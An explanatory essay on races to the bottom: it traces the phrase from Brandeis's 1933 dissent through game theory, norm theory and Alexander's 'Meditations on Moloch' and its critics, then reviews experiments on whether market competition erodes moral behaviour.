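# Races to the bottom: does competition erode shared norms, and can cultural evolution hold them in place?

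## What is a race to the bottom, and what would it mean for a norm to be stable?

A race to the bottom is a process in which competitors, one after another, abandon a standard that all of them would prefer to keep. Each abandons it because rivals without it are gaining ground, and each one that does so adds to the pressure on the rest. Lawyers and economists use the phrase mostly for governments that lower taxes or loosen regulations to attract business, but the same pattern could arise wherever keeping a shared standard puts a competitor at a disadvantage. People disagree about how far the process can go. Some argue that strong enough competition eliminates everything that does not help a competitor win. Others reply that competition itself produced norms and institutions, and that the ways people learn from one another can sustain them.

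### Origin of the phrase

The idea appears in the *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933) in Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee, a US Supreme Court case about chain stores. Florida charged chains a higher licence fee per shop than it charged independents. According to the opinions in the Federalist Society's *Louis K Liggett Co v Lee* (2024), the owner of one shop paid the state $5 a year, while the owner of a hundred shops in more than one county paid an average of $33.65 per shop. The majority struck down the extra charge on chains that crossed county lines. Brandeis would have kept it. To explain why a state might want to hold large companies back, he described how the states had lost their earlier limits on them.

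For much of the nineteenth century, American states capped the capital of business corporations, and New York generally barred one company from holding shares in another. New Jersey then began to offer more permissive charters, even to companies that did all their business elsewhere. New York dropped its cap in 1890, after companies had started to leave. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, arguing that the firm would otherwise move to New Jersey. Companies continued to leave, and New Jersey incorporated 1,336 companies in the first seven months of 1899, with a total authorised capital of more than two billion dollars.

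Brandeis thought the leading states had dropped their limits on corporations while still believing in them. Any company could avoid a local rule by getting a charter in another state, so these states had concluded that insisting on the limits was futile, and they did not want to lose all the revenue and control that came with incorporation at home. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote. Brandeis was inferring the states' motives, and he hedged the inference with "appears". The order of events fits his account, but it would also fit if legislators had come to think the old limits were obsolete.

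The modern phrase came four decades later, in a 1974 article by William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The article examined the company law of Delaware, by then the favoured legal home of large corporations, and accused the state of leading a "race for the bottom". Other scholars believe that the same competition improves state laws, a "race to the top". The legal scholar William Magnuson says the field is generally divided between these two views.

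### Dilemmas, coordination problems and promises

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, can state Brandeis's story exactly. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep or drop a limit on company size, and each ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's ranking comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
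| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its limit, A does better by dropping its own (4 rather than 3), because companies move to A. If B drops its limit, A still does better by dropping (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both drop their limits and get 2, when they could have had 3 by keeping them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if all defect. Both dropping is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour from which no one gains by departing alone.

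Suppose the same two states each choose a railway gauge. Wide track costs more to lay but carries more freight, and trains can cross the border only if the gauges match.

| | B builds wide | B builds narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds wide** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **A builds narrow** | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here the states face a coordination problem, a situation with several stable outcomes in which each party wants to match the others. Both states using wide track is an equilibrium, and so is both using narrow track. They may still fail to match, or settle on narrow track when both would prefer wide.

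A promise can solve the railway problem. If A announces that it will build wide and B believes it, B's best reply is to build wide, and A then wants to do what it announced. The economist Joseph Farrell called such a statement self-committing and thought that listeners should believe it. The game theorist Robert Aumann set a stricter test, under which the statement must also be self-signalling, meaning that the speaker would want others to believe it only if it were true. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo 2007) examines both tests. A's announcement passes Aumann's test because if A secretly meant to build narrow, it would want B to build narrow too (for a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and would have no reason to announce the opposite. But if the reward for building narrow beside a wide neighbour rose from 2 to 3.5, A would want B to build wide whatever A itself intended, so B would learn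 very little from the announcement.

A's promise to keep its limit on company size fails both tests. Even if B believes the promise, B does best to drop its own limit, and A does best to break its word. A state that planned all along to drop its limit would be just as eager for its rival to believe the promise.

People in laboratories do better than this reasoning implies. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words* reports an experiment with three simple games in which players cooperated and coordinated more when they could announce their plans than when they knew nothing about each other, although the benefit varied with the game. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, likewise argue that people should sometimes believe such talk, but that it does not generally lead to efficient results. Research surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) may help explain why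 talk works. Conversation raised cooperation in social dilemmas only when players could discuss relevant topics, apparently because it drew their attention to rules of behaviour they already recognised. A player who feels bound to keep a promise values the outcomes differently, so the game is no longer the one in the first table.

### Values, norms and institutions

A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, whether or not it helps the agent compete. A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who breaks it. An institution is a set of explicit rules with a way to monitor and enforce them. A grocer who gives honest weight because cheating disgusts him is acting on a value. If he does it because the other grocers in town do and would think badly of him otherwise, he is following a norm. If an inspector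 checks his scales against a legal standard and can fine him, he is also subject to an institution.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account is central to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, separates two expectations behind a norm. People must believe that enough others conform, and that enough others expect them to conform and will perhaps punish them if they don't. How many is enough varies from person to person. Someone will comply in a group that meets their threshold but may ignore the same norm in a group that doesn't. A shared habit such as brushing one's teeth is different because people would keep doing it whatever others did.

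Bicchieri also argues that a norm changes the game. A person who holds a norm of cooperation, and expects her partner to follow it, no longer ranks cheating a cooperator as the best result. Her rankings in the social dilemma then match those in the railway table, with "keep" in place of "wide" and "drop" in place of "narrow". Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, though mutual abandonment remains one too. Bicchieri's account explains why people can stay at the better outcome once they are there, but not how they reach it.

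Norms need not be written down, although laws sometimes repeat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the example of which side of the road people drive on. A legislature can quickly amend a statute, but no one has a comparable procedure for changing a norm. Still, writing a rule down does not make it stable. New York's cap on capital was law, and it failed because companies could escape it. The philosopher Francesco Guala defines institutions as rules in equilibrium, which guide people only as long as each person has reason to follow them if others do.

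### Three kinds of erosion

People may stop obeying a norm that they still hold. Brandeis described the states' retreat in these terms, and the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported a starker case in 1972 among the Ik of Uganda. Starving hunters went out alone to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share the kill with, because they still felt bound to share. Later researchers have disputed much of Turnbull's account. If people still hold the norm, easing the pressure may be enough to bring the behaviour back.

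People may also stop holding the norm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a large band of thieves moves into a community with strict norms of honesty. The residents gradually stop expecting honesty from anyone, and because their own honesty depended on that expectation, they see no reason to stay honest. Driving out the thieves would not restore the norm at once, because the residents would first have to learn to trust each other again.

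In the remaining case, competitors who never had the norm replace those who do, without anyone changing their mind. For example, a shop that keeps a costly standard closes, and a rival without the standard takes over its customers. Brandeis had a related worry about Florida, where independent retailers faced enormous companies, and five of the plaintiffs ran 19,718 stores between them across the country. He thought citizens might believe the chains were turning independent tradesmen into clerks. Moral persuasion does little to prevent replacement, and interviews with the surviving firms might not find anyone who had abandoned a principle.

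### How norms spread

Cultural evolution is change in socially learned behaviour through variation, transmission and selective retention. The change need not be progress. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define the three parts in *Machine Culture*. Variation is the existence of different cultural traits in a population, such as several customs for dividing a catch. Transmission is the passing of traits from person to person, for instance by teaching or observation. Selection occurs when people adopt some traits more readily than others because they are useful or popular, or fit with what people already do. "Culture" here includes norms and institutional rules as well as skills and beliefs. People can acquire it from peers, teachers and books as well as from parents, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes.

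Selection depends heavily on whom people copy. Under payoff-biased imitation, they copy those who appear to be doing best. Suppose that members of a large population meet in random pairs to play the social dilemma, that a share *p* of them keep a standard, and that the numbers in the table are now earnings. Someone who keeps the standard earns 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 2*p*. Someone who drops it earns 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Those who drop it earn 1 more whatever *p* is, so imitators keep abandoning the standard until it is gone. In the railway game, the result of the same rule depends on how many people already use each track. If *p* is the share who build wide track, they earn 1 + 3*p* on average and builders of narrow track earn 3 − *p*, so wide track spreads if more than half the population already uses it and dies out if fewer do.

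Under conformist transmission, people copy the most common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict. Suppose 60% of a population keep a standard, and each newcomer looks at three people at random and copies the majority. The chance that at least two of the three keep the standard is 64.8%, so the share who keep it rises to about 65% in the first round and 72% in the next. If the share starts at 40%, it falls to about 35% in the first round. Conformity therefore strengthens whatever behaviour is already common, useful or not, which is why it can create and preserve differences between groups.

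### What "stable" can mean

A norm is stable in the weakest sense if nobody gains by breaking it when everyone else complies, meaning that compliance is an equilibrium. A norm that passes this test may still collapse if a tenth of the population defects together, so stability also depends on how large a minority the norm can withstand. Even a secure norm can fail when conditions change. New York kept some limit on corporate capital for decades, until New Jersey's charters changed the consequences of keeping one.

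The two learning rules show how a norm can be stable in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose that people in the social dilemma tend to copy both those who earn more and the majority. In each round, payoff-biased imitation lowers the share of keepers, *p*, by *b* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *b* measures how strongly people react to the one-point difference in earnings. Conformity changes it by *c* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), where *c* measures the strength of conformity. The norm spreads only if 2*p* − 1 is greater than *b*/*c*. If *b* is half of *c*, keepers must make up more than three quarters of the population, so the norm survives a single defector or a minority smaller than a quarter. But if stronger competition makes people respond more to differences in earnings and *b* rises to equal *c*, no majority is large enough, and the first defector starts a decline that does not stop. Real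 people do not copy each other this mechanically, and the model leaves out punishment, which can make defection unprofitable. It does show that a long record of stability is weak evidence about what would happen under stronger competition.

A stable norm can still be bad. Two states with narrow track are in equilibrium even though both would prefer wide track. Bicchieri points to corruption, which can persist even when it brings a society close to collapse, and other researchers have used similar reasoning to explain how duelling and honour killings became stable. Sometimes people keep up a practice they do not favour. In a study that the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in 1972, all the landlords were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would do the same.

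## How can competition destroy something that every competitor values?

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, makes the best-known general argument that competition can destroy things all the competitors value. Alexander uses Moloch, the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for incentives that lead people to results none of them want. Allen Ginsberg had used the name in his poem *Howl* for whatever had filled the world with prisons and smokestacks.

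The argument begins with a competition for one thing, such as profit, votes or military strength. Someone finds a way to get more of it by giving up something that all the competitors value. Those who make the trade get ahead, and the rest must do the same or lose their place. Once everyone has made the trade, nobody has an advantage, but what they gave up is gone. Then someone finds another value to trade. Alexander thinks that if the competition is intense enough, this continues until people "cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse".

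One of his examples is the competition for houses in good school districts. A family with two incomes can outbid a family with one. Once every family has two incomes, prices have risen, and each family gets about the same house as before but has less time for its children. He sees the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and governments that cut taxes to attract business, and he calls all of them races to the bottom.

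### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's most detailed example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of a document he had written about five years earlier to argue that free markets sometimes need regulation. A thousand companies each own one fish farm on the same lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. If all thousand farms pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

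Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The others notice and begin to switch theirs off too.

If *m* farms run filters, the other 1,000 − *m* pollute, so each farm earns 1,000 − (1,000 − *m*) = *m* dollars before any filter costs. A polluter keeps all *m* dollars, and a farm with a filter keeps *m* − 300.

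| Farms running filters | Each of them earns | Each polluter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $700 | – |
| 999 | $699 | $999 |
| 700 | $400 | $700 |
| 600 | $300 | $600 |
| 300 | $0 | $300 |
| 0 | – | $0 |

Once more than 300 owners have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they earned when everyone filtered. Still, no owner gains by being the only one to switch back on, because a filter costs its owner $300 and returns only $1 of the $1,000 it saves the thousand farms in total. This is a social dilemma with a thousand players, and the only equilibrium is for all of them to pollute.

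A pact to filter would unravel, because each member could earn more by leaving. Any group of more than 300 farms would do better by filtering together than if everyone polluted. If 400 joined, each would earn $100 instead of nothing. But the 600 farms outside the pact would earn $400 each, and a member that left a pact of *m* farms would gain (*m* − 1) − (*m* − 300) = $299, whatever the pact's size. In the FAQ, Steve persuades everyone to sign except a man called Mike, who then earns $999, and the pact unravels as the first arrangement did. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because the water carries waste across any boundary. Alexander concludes that the most profitable solution is for someone to threaten force against any farm that doesn't filter. He argues that real fishermen behave in much the same way, worrying when they hear that a fishery may collapse but continuing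 to fish because their competitors would take whatever they left.

### Replacement without a change of mind

Steve's neighbours switch off their filters because polluting pays better. In another of Alexander's examples, those who keep a value are gradually replaced by those who give it up. Rats colonise an island and live comfortably, making art, until there are as many of them as the food supply can support. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no artists are left, even though the last ones may have valued art as much as the first did.

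Both processes could happen on the lake. When fewer than 300 farms run filters, each farm that runs one loses money every month. An owner who refuses on principle to pollute will go bankrupt.

A change in incentives can act very quickly, because every owner could switch off a filter in the same week, and could switch it back on if a fine made polluting unprofitable. Selection among competitors who never change takes longer, and how long depends on how much faster one kind grows than the other. Suppose that careful firms hold 90% of a market and grow by 5% a year, while careless firms hold 10% and grow by 7%. The careful firms start out nine times as large as the careless ones, and each year that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.05/1.07. The two groups are equal when

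9 × (1.05/1.07)^*t* = 1, so *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.07/1.05) ≈ 116 years.

If the careless firms grow by 15% a year instead, they reach parity in about 24 years. If they start with 1% of the market rather than the 10% in the first example, the time to parity only about doubles, to 244 years at 7% growth or 51 years at 15%.

An advantage of two percentage points would have to last for more than a century, through changes in law, technology and taste, before careless firms drew level. It is hard to be confident that any business practice would keep its advantage for that long. An advantage of ten points would need to last only about a generation. The careful firms never shrink in this example. By the time careless firms with a two-point advantage catch up, the careful ones have grown to about 290 times their original size, though they have lost their majority and perhaps their influence over how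 the industry behaves. In a market that isn't growing, the same difference in growth rates would make the careful firms shrink.

### Four brakes on the process

Many things that don't help anyone win have survived a long history of competition, and Alexander gives four reasons why. Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) repeats them in *Moloch Hasn't Won* and calls the list incomplete.

The first is excess resources, or slack. A competitor with more than it needs to survive can spend the surplus on things that do not help it win. Alexander compares the present to the period just after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat. A farm that earns $1,000 a month can afford a $300 filter, while a farm that barely breaks even can't. However, slack only guarantees that the farms that buy filters survive, not that they keep their share of the market.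 Their share stays the same if rivals who skip the filter spend the savings on holidays, but it shrinks if those rivals buy more farms, even while the owners with filters make a good living.

Physical limits can also stop a race before it reaches the bottom. A slave owner who starves and exhausts people gets less work out of them, so beyond some point more cruelty brings in less money. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that slavery in the American South was probably inefficient compared with ancient systems in which slaves could often earn wages and buy their freedom. But the economists Conrad and Meyer found in 1958 that Southern slavery was profitable for the average owner. According to Econlib, later research firmly established their result, with average returns of 8 to 10 percent, about what other capital earned. A gentler system might have paid even better, but an extremely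 cruel one was still profitable enough to survive in a competitive market, so physical limits may protect very little of what people care about.

Competitors may also need to satisfy people to win. A profit-maximising coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let quality fall too far, or customers will stop buying, and it can't cut wages too far, or workers will leave. Alexander considers this one of civilisation's great achievements but thinks it is fragile. If a toxic pesticide raises yields and customers don't know about it, the plantation gains by using it. If five people compete for every job, it can cut wages. If the plantation stands on the habitat of a rare bird that neither its workers nor its customers care about, nothing in the market protects the bird.

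The remaining brake is coordination, by which Alexander means agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments enforce them with laws and police, and students by shunning classmates who cheat. But the people who run such institutions compete with each other for jobs, votes and status, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own.

Alexander expects technology to weaken these restraints on competition, because inventions create new ways to gain an advantage by sacrificing a value. Drugs and tracking devices could raise the physical limits on how hard an owner can work a slave. A plantation with a coffee-picking machine would no longer have to offer workers anything, and people without wages have little influence as customers either. If minds could run on computers and copy themselves, they might multiply until they had used up all spare resources. He is less certain how technology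 will affect coordination, since the internet helps people to organise but also lets them trade in ways that no government can trace or stop.

But technology has often weakened these traps. Most human populations before the Industrial Revolution were in a position like the rats', because population growth tended to use up any gain in production. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, José Luis Ricón points out that rapid innovation ended that trap, though hardly anyone had set out to end it, and that birth rates in rich countries have since fallen below two children per woman. He also expects that an independent laboratory, a government or the customers themselves would eventually discover the pesticide in the coffee. *Why So Much Moloch* gives a more mixed history, in which people solved many older coordination problems, for example by eradicating smallpox and adopting common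 units of measurement, but then built a civilisation so large that new failures appeared at the global scale. An invention can worsen these traps by making it more profitable to abandon a value, or weaken them by making it easier to catch those who do.

### Are the examples really traps?

Ricón doubts that everything on Alexander's list belongs there. A sweatshop owner who doesn't care whether his building is safe gives up nothing he values when he neglects it. Companies that receive government subsidies want them to continue. These outcomes may be bad, but they are not races to the bottom. Being able to make a pact would not lead the sweatshop owners to help their workers, because the owners wouldn't want one. The dialogue *Meditations on Mot* makes the related complaint that blaming every problem on failed coordination explains about as little as blaming every problem on missing technology.

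Both criticisms count against Moloch as a general explanation for the world's troubles. They don't affect the fish farm example, where the payoffs are explicit and every owner would rather have $700 than nothing. Showing that a real industry is in the same position would require evidence that its members want the standard they are abandoning.

### Foresight

Ricón thinks markets are much less dangerous than the comparison with the rats implies, because people can foresee disasters, while evolution works without foresight. He applies the point to Alexander's imaginary country, where everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day because they expect the other citizens to kill anyone who refuses. Members of a family could agree in private that the system is absurd and that they won't kill each other, and similar conversations could spread until the rule collapsed.

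His solution seems plausible for that country because nobody there benefits from the shocks. Anyone who becomes convinced that the others will stop wants to stop too, so this is a coordination problem, like choosing a railway gauge. The fish farmers in Alexander's story fully understand their situation, but that doesn't help them, because a farmer who becomes convinced that everyone else will filter still gains $299 by polluting.

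Ricón therefore has the owners use their foresight to write a contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign. A court fines anyone who later breaks it. Mike can no longer stay out while the others filter, because without his signature there is no contract and he earns nothing. If he signs, he earns $700. He might still refuse to sign unless each of the others pays him some amount *P*, which would give him 700 + 999*P* and leave them with 700 − *P* each. Ricón would let the courts settle such disputes by deciding whether anyone had a right to pollute the lake.

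The contract shows that the owners can save the lake by choosing the rule themselves, without a ruler to impose filters. But it relies on a court with power over all of them, and enforced agreements are one of Alexander's own four brakes. Groups without a court need some other way to make members keep a pact, and foresight alone is not enough.

### Repeated dealings

People rarely play a prisoner's dilemma only once, according to Ricón. Most people deal with each other repeatedly and can base their future cooperation on how others have behaved.

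Suppose each owner on the lake runs a filter until someone stops, then switches off for good the following month. An owner who keeps filtering earns $700 a month, while one who switches off first earns $999 that month and nothing afterward. Let *d* be the chance that the business continues from one month to the next. Filtering forever is worth $700/(1 − *d*) on average, which is more than $999 if *d* is greater than 299/999, or about 0.30. So even an owner who thinks the business has only a one-in-three chance of surviving to next month does best to keep filtering.

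This shows that even a selfish owner can have a reason to filter. When the game repeats, universal filtering can be an equilibrium, although universal pollution remains one as well. The threat is the weak point, because one broken filter, or a false rumour about one, would lead 999 owners to ruin themselves in retaliation, and they may not be able to tell whose waste is in the water. Two or three firms that watch each other closely could probably manage something gentler and more reliable, but a thousand would struggle to. The threat also would not deter a competitor who farms a different lake and sells in the same market, because he would not be hurt if the others switched off their filters.

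### Imperfect selfishness

Ricón suggests that much of the problem would disappear if Alexander assumed people were 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. As a rough test, suppose this means that a fish farm owner values a dollar earned by another farm at five cents. A filter brings the owner $1 and the other farms $999, so the owner values it at about $51 (1 + 999 × 0.05), but it costs $300. Owners would have to value each other's dollars at about 30 cents before filtering became worthwhile. If it instead means that 5% of the owners will filter whatever happens, those 50 farms would each lose $250 a month and probably close.

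A little concern for others could matter more in politics than on the farm. Voting for a rule that requires filters, or helping to draft one, costs an owner far less than $300 a month, and Ricón argues that people need only a little goodwill to build such institutions. However, the cooperation that players show in laboratory games may not survive strong competition. Ricón's objection limits the argument to standards that are expensive for each competitor to keep. Mild altruism may be enough to preserve a standard that costs little and helps many people.

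### How rare is perfect competition?

Under perfect competition, many small firms sell the same product, none of them can influence the price, and none earns more than it needs to stay in business. A principle that raised a firm's costs would therefore bankrupt it. Ricón replies that real markets are seldom like this. Competitors sometimes join forces. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com merged on equal terms in 2000 because they feared that a financial crash would ruin them both before either could win. Mowshowitz also traces much of the despair about Moloch to the habit of treating every competition as effectively perfect, at least in the long run.

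If three companies own about 333 fish farms each, a filter on one farm still costs $300, but it now saves the owner about $333 because the owner's other farms benefit too. Each company therefore installs filters on all its farms, without any pact, law or goodwill. However, three companies could also find it easier to agree on high prices, which would weaken the pressure to serve customers, one of the brakes Alexander lists on races to the bottom.

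This is Ricón's strongest objection. Most firms have some freedom to spend money on things other than profit, which refutes the prediction that ordinary markets will strip away every other value. It does not refute the conditional claim that the closer a market comes to perfect competition, the less its members can afford to spend on anything that doesn't help them compete. Ricón himself leaves two cases unsolved, a future economy of digital minds that copy themselves and a superintelligent AI with bad goals. Careful firms can also lose their majority in a market that is far from perfectly competitive. In the growth example, both kinds of firm prospered throughout, and the careless ones only had to reinvest a little more of their earnings.

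## Does competition make people behave less morally?

Ricón hopes that a little goodwill can protect standards that demand only small sacrifices, but that depends on people still acting on their goodwill when they compete. Montesquieu thought commerce softened people's manners, while Marx expected markets to make them dishonest. Since 2013, economists have studied the question in experiments where people can earn money by harming someone who has no part in the deal.

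### A mouse or ten euros

Armin Falk and Nora Szech began the current dispute with *Morals and Markets* (2013). They offered people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died without the experiment. The experimenters bought and looked after the ones that participants saved.

When people decided alone, 45.9% chose to take €10 and let a mouse die. In a two-person market, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that market, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less in at least one of ten rounds. The share was 75.9% in a larger market, which had seven buyers and nine sellers according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

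Falk suggested in the University of Bonn's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), that traders in large markets tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." This is the replacement excuse, that abstaining is pointless because someone else would do the harm anyway. People behaved much the same alone and in markets when the goods had no moral significance. Szech attributed this to nobody needing an excuse to trade them.

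Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, replied that Falk and Szech had the comparison backwards. Someone choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate rarely haggles, and instead accepts or refuses a fixed price, as the people deciding alone did. Breyer and Weimann also found that the share of mice killed was nearly the same in both conditions, at 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% in the two-person market. Falk and Szech argued that only 21.1% of the mice in the market should have died if nobody's values had changed, because both traders would have to be willing to accept €10 (0.459 × 0.459). But that calculation leaves out some possible deals, since a person who would take €4 can agree with a person who wants €16.

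A rough calculation still supports Falk and Szech on this point. Among people who decided alone from a list of prices, 27.1% refused even €50, according to a passage from the study quoted in *Markets Tempt*. About another 27% wanted more than €10 but did have a price. Even if all of them could reach a deal with any of the 45.9% who would take €10 or less, only about 46% of pairs would trade (0.459² + 2 × 0.459 × 0.27). The true limit is probably well below that, because some of them would have wanted more than the €20 available. So the traders agreed to more deaths than people's separate answers implied.

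The market wasn't necessarily responsible. Breyer and Weimann pointed out that Falk and Szech had changed several things at once, including how many people shared the decision and how many times they made it.

### Ten chances instead of one

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied the number of rounds separately from whether people bargained. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some bargained in pairs over how to split the 20 francs, while others decided, without bargaining, which splits they would accept. Within each group, some people did this once and others ten times. The table shows the share willing to take 10 francs or less.

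| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Without bargaining** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Bargaining** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech had in effect compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, and the difference between those cells is close to the one they found. But when the number of rounds was the same, bargaining had no clear effect.

Part of the effect of repetition comes from how both teams measured it. They recorded the lowest amount a person would accept in any round, so people whose price varied had ten chances to give a low one. Of the 98 people who decided ten times without bargaining, 41 never changed their price, and 41.5% of those would take 10 francs or less, the same share as in a single round. Among the 57 who did change it, 89.5% went that low at least once. Using each person's median price instead lowers the ten-round figures to about 57% with or without bargaining,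 which is still higher than in a single round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may make people feel entitled to a selfish one in another. They conclude that these two experiments don't show that markets erode moral values, but they don't rule out that markets sometimes do.

### When anyone can take your place

The excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway is false in a two-person market, because either person can save the mouse by refusing. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman created a market in which this excuse could be true.

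Five buyers and five sellers traded units of an imaginary good for real money. Each sale cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, enough for four doses of measles vaccine. The gain shared by the buyer and seller fell from €3.80 for the earliest sales to €0.20 for the last. In a practice round that didn't affect donations, every group sold every unit, so if a group later stopped early, its members probably did not want to cancel more donations.

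The researchers ran three versions of the market. In SINGLE, each person could trade one unit, and the market could sell five. In MULTI, each person could trade three, and the market could sell fifteen. In both, anyone who refused to trade reduced the number of units the market could sell. In FULL, the market could also sell fifteen units, but each person could trade all fifteen, so if someone refused to trade, others could still make every sale.

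| | SINGLE | MULTI | FULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of possible units sold** | 75.5% | 78.3% | 99% |
| **Traders who attempted the least profitable sales** | 16% | 32% | 83% |

The last three sales in FULL earned the traders €0.60 in total and cancelled €4.50 in donations. When the same people decided alone, only 9% were willing to cancel a donation for €0.20.

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, 89% of the traders in SINGLE cancelled at least one donation for €1.50 or less over four rounds, compared with 59% of people who made the decision alone four times. Repetition therefore did not explain the whole difference, although it had in Zurich. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the contrast between MULTI and FULL.

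### An excuse or a few careless traders?

FULL could have sold out in two ways. A few people who cared little about vaccines might have made all the last sales while everyone else abstained, which would be a form of selection, with nobody changing their behaviour. Or people who did care might have joined in because they expected others to make the sales anyway.

The trading records support the second explanation. Of the half of traders who had cared least about the donations when deciding alone, 94% attempted the least profitable sales, but so did 72% of the other half. The researchers then formed new groups under the same rules. Some groups contained only people with a middling concern for the donations, and others contained only people from the two extremes. Everyone knew which kind of group they were in. The middling groups sold 99.8% of their units and the extreme groups sold 100%, so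 a market could sell nearly all its units even without members who cared unusually little about the donations.

In another test, the researchers changed what traders expected of one another. Just before the thirteenth sale, they told some groups about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to make that sale, and other groups about one in which nobody had. Traders told about the busier session expected about seven others to be active, while the rest expected fewer than four. Among the traders who moved first, 70% of those told about the busier session tried to make the sale, compared with 44% of the rest.

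Expectations clearly mattered, but this test does not isolate the replacement excuse. Bicchieri's account of norms predicts the same result, because learning that others break a norm makes people less willing to follow it. Traders in MULTI were much harder to replace, yet those who expected more activity from others were still more likely to trade. The difference between MULTI and FULL is better evidence for the excuse, since the researchers changed only the limit on each trader.

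In FULL, the excuse was also largely true. Refusing one of the last sales would probably have saved no vaccines, but only because so many other traders were reasoning the same way. Suppose every trader values a donation at €1.42, the average when people decided alone, and would gain €0.10 from a sale. Each will refuse the sale if they expect nobody else to make it, and take the €0.10 if they expect someone else will. Everyone refusing and everyone trading are therefore both equilibria, so these traders, unlike the fish farmers, face a coordination problem. But one buyer and one seller who don't care about the vaccines would be enough to make the excuse true for everyone else.

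The norm against cancelling donations survived in all these markets. Afterwards, participants rated how acceptable they thought it was to cancel a €1.50 donation for €1. They judged it less harshly in a market than in a private decision, but on average they still rated it "somewhat socially inappropriate" or worse in every version of the market, with no detectable difference between MULTI and FULL. People in FULL broke a norm they still recognised, as Brandeis thought the American states had done.

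The norm might not have lasted through years of such trading. After MULTI and FULL, people deciding alone valued a €1.50 donation about €0.20 less than they had before, and they underestimated how much others cared about it. Such underestimates could eventually weaken the norm. A stricter norm might hold up better. Ziegler and colleagues mention an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir in which people did not use the replacement excuse when the selfish choice counted as immoral under a norm. Traders in FULL also could not punish one another, and punishment can make a large difference in other experiments.

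### Forty-five experiments on one question

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, examined how much the answer depends on the experiment's design. They invited research teams to design an online test of whether competition affects moral behaviour. Of the 95 teams that submitted a design, they selected 50 at random, and 45 of those delivered working software. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

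The designs differed greatly. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and immorality was measured by how much they exaggerated. Those in the competitive version earned a bonus for reporting more correct answers than a rival. In another, the best of 25 players at a tedious task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity. A third awarded symbolic medals before letting players raise or lower each other's earnings.

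On average, competition reduced moral behaviour by a small amount, about 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive version would behave less morally than one from the other version about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. In the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly, competition had no clear effect on average.

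The true effect of competition varied widely across study designs, with a standard deviation between 0.169 and 0.185 after allowing for chance differences between samples. That is about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten designs, so two teams could easily reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

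A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem. Huber and colleagues expect one randomly chosen design with about 400 participants to give a result anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308. With unlimited participants, the range would still be −0.415 to 0.246, because a larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't change the design. The features the researchers examined, such as whether people could win by behaving badly, explained at most 6.4% of the variation.

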